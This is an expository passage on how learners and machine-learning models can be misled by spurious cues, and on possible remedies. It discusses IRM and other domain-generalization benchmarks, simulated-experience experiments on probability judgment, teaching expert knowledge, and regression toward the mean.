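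None of the other eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, no matter how the researchers chose the settings. Group DRO may have done worse here than on Waterbirds partly because its groups were whole environments, with no labels for a suspected cue.

IRM did much better on the coloured digits, but only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled images from the hidden environment. An engineer who instead chooses the settings that give the highest accuracy in the two training environments will end up with a network that uses colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it valid to compare methods using settings chosen with the hidden environment, since an engineer wouldn't normally have access to it.

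They stress that their results do not refute earlier work. Ordinary training did so well partly because they used larger networks and varied the images more than many earlier researchers had, and other methods might improve with the same care. But IRM also has theoretical problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple case in which it selects a stable predictor that does worse in new environments.

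Later results were mixed. On five of the DomainBed datasets, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reported 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) introduced a method that scored 59.9% in a test with a reversed cue, compared with 21.1% for ordinary training and 21.5% for IRM. The method's own designers reported this gain, and it concerns one artificial task.

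These comparisons used image networks far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so they don't show which method an engineer should choose today. Researchers were still developing new versions of IRM in 2025, and the problem they were trying to solve remained. In a comparison from that year, chest X-ray models still did markedly worse on data from other hospitals.

### Simulated experience

Sometimes feedback is accurate, but a person would have to wait years to see enough of it. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (2011), Hogarth and Soyer used a computer to simulate that experience and asked when people judge probabilities better from experience than from a description. Their method relies on people's ability to keep track of frequencies.

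Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects it in 80% of them but also gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 80 ill people and 990 healthy ones test positive, so someone who tests positive has only a 7.5% chance (80/1,070) of being ill. Many people would guess that the person is probably ill. With a simulation, a person can click through positive cases one at a time and learn after each whether that patient is ill. After 200 clicks she will have seen about 15 ill patients, and she can estimate the chance well without knowing the formula.

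*Experiencing simulated outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2010), the working paper behind the article, reports two experiments. In the first, participants with varying knowledge of statistics answered seven well-known probability problems with and without simulated experience, so the researchers could compare the same people's answers as well as different groups. In the second, participants interpreted the results of a regression analysis, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. Hogarth and colleagues later wrote that people who used the simulations were confident in their answers and quite accurate on problems that people typically get wrong.

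But a simulation teaches the wrong pattern if its model is wrong. If the programmer in the example mistakenly sets the false-alarm rate at 2%, about 58 of the 200 simulated patients will be ill instead of 15. The user will learn that a positive test means a 29% chance of disease, which is far too high for the real clinic, and more clicks will only make her more confident in that figure.

The experiments on probability problems don't test this danger, because each problem specifies the correct model. They show that people can learn from a good simulation, but leave open whether people can recognise a bad one. People might be just as confident after using a bad simulation as after using a good one.

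Simulation therefore moves the problem from the learner to the programmer, which can still be an improvement. The programmer has to write down the false-alarm rate, so a colleague can check it against laboratory records, which nobody can do with the assumptions behind a doctor's hunch. Simulation helps less when the programmer has to guess. She can specify the odds in a card game exactly, but people who trained on her simulation of next year's stock market would mostly learn what she believes about it.

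AI systems can also learn from simulations, where a designer can easily add exceptions. The researchers who studied CoinRun could move the coin in 2% of levels because they controlled the game and knew that its position was the problem. If every level had contained another misleading pattern that they hadn't noticed, the agent could still have learned it.

### Teaching what others have learned

A single causal fact from a textbook can correct a belief that decades of misleading experience would only strengthen. For example, a medical student can be taught that germs travel on hands before she infects any patients.

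Expert knowledge is harder to teach when it is intuitive. Larrick and Feiler explain that practice turns deliberate steps into automatic ones, so experts often struggle to describe how they decide. Their accounts can be incomplete or wrong, and they may become worse teachers as they become more skilled. Interviewing experts about particular cases can help, as it did with the nurses who noticed infections in premature babies.

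Even an accurate list of cues doesn't help everyone. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from a written list of everything visible in them, or from the list followed by the photograph. Only some of the listed cues mattered. Trainees were more accurate when they read the list before looking. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because it interfered with their habit of looking straight at the relevant features.

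Teachers can also choose what people practise on. According to Larrick and Feiler, people stop improving if they keep repeating familiar tasks, and the best performers deliberately work on unfamiliar ones. An experienced climber could choose routes where the large holds aren't red, which a beginner wouldn't think to do.

Other lessons come from statistics. Hogarth (2017), in *Intuition*, proposed a simple rule to help people allow for regression toward the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The usual statistical correction is also short:

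expected result = average + correlation × (first result − average)

If two tests have the same average and spread, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, someone who scores 20 points above average on the first should score about 10 points above average on the second. A manager who doesn't know that extreme results tend to be followed by more average ones may scold an employee after an unusually bad month, see better results the next month and conclude that scolding works.

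Similarly, people can mark which parts of an image are relevant for a model. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that outlines of the objects in a picture could help select the features that the last layer uses. For X-rays, a radiologist could outline the lungs, which would exclude the metal markers outside them. But in the pneumonia study, most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so outlines alone might not remove that shortcut.

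### What a remedy has to add

Each of these remedies adds something that the original feedback lacked. Random acceptance adds outcomes for people the employer would have rejected, and a coin toss adds cases where one cue appears without the other. Group labels identify which cue a training program should not rely on. IRM adds the assumption that patterns that hold in several places will hold in the next one, while simulations and teaching add someone else's account of how the world works.

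They have to add something, because the same record can fit more than one explanation. No calculation on the 100 days of barometer readings could show whether the needle caused the storms. When someone claims that a method can separate causes from correlates using the original data alone, it helps to ask what the method assumes. For instance, *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method called ZIN that works out the environments by itself, but assumes that the training environments are all mixtures of a fixed number of basic ones.

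Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly point out that every method they compared, including ordinary training, assumes that something stays the same between training and use. Engineers can't test that assumption without data from the setting where they will use the model.

Getting some of that data can take less work than inventing a better method. If an engineer at the first hospital in the X-ray example asked a radiologist to label 100 images from the second, the engineer would probably find that the model's accuracy on them was between 40% and 60% instead of the usual 95%, and would know that something was wrong. Because the scanner doesn't predict the diagnosis at the second hospital, she could then retrain the model's last layer on more labelled images from there.
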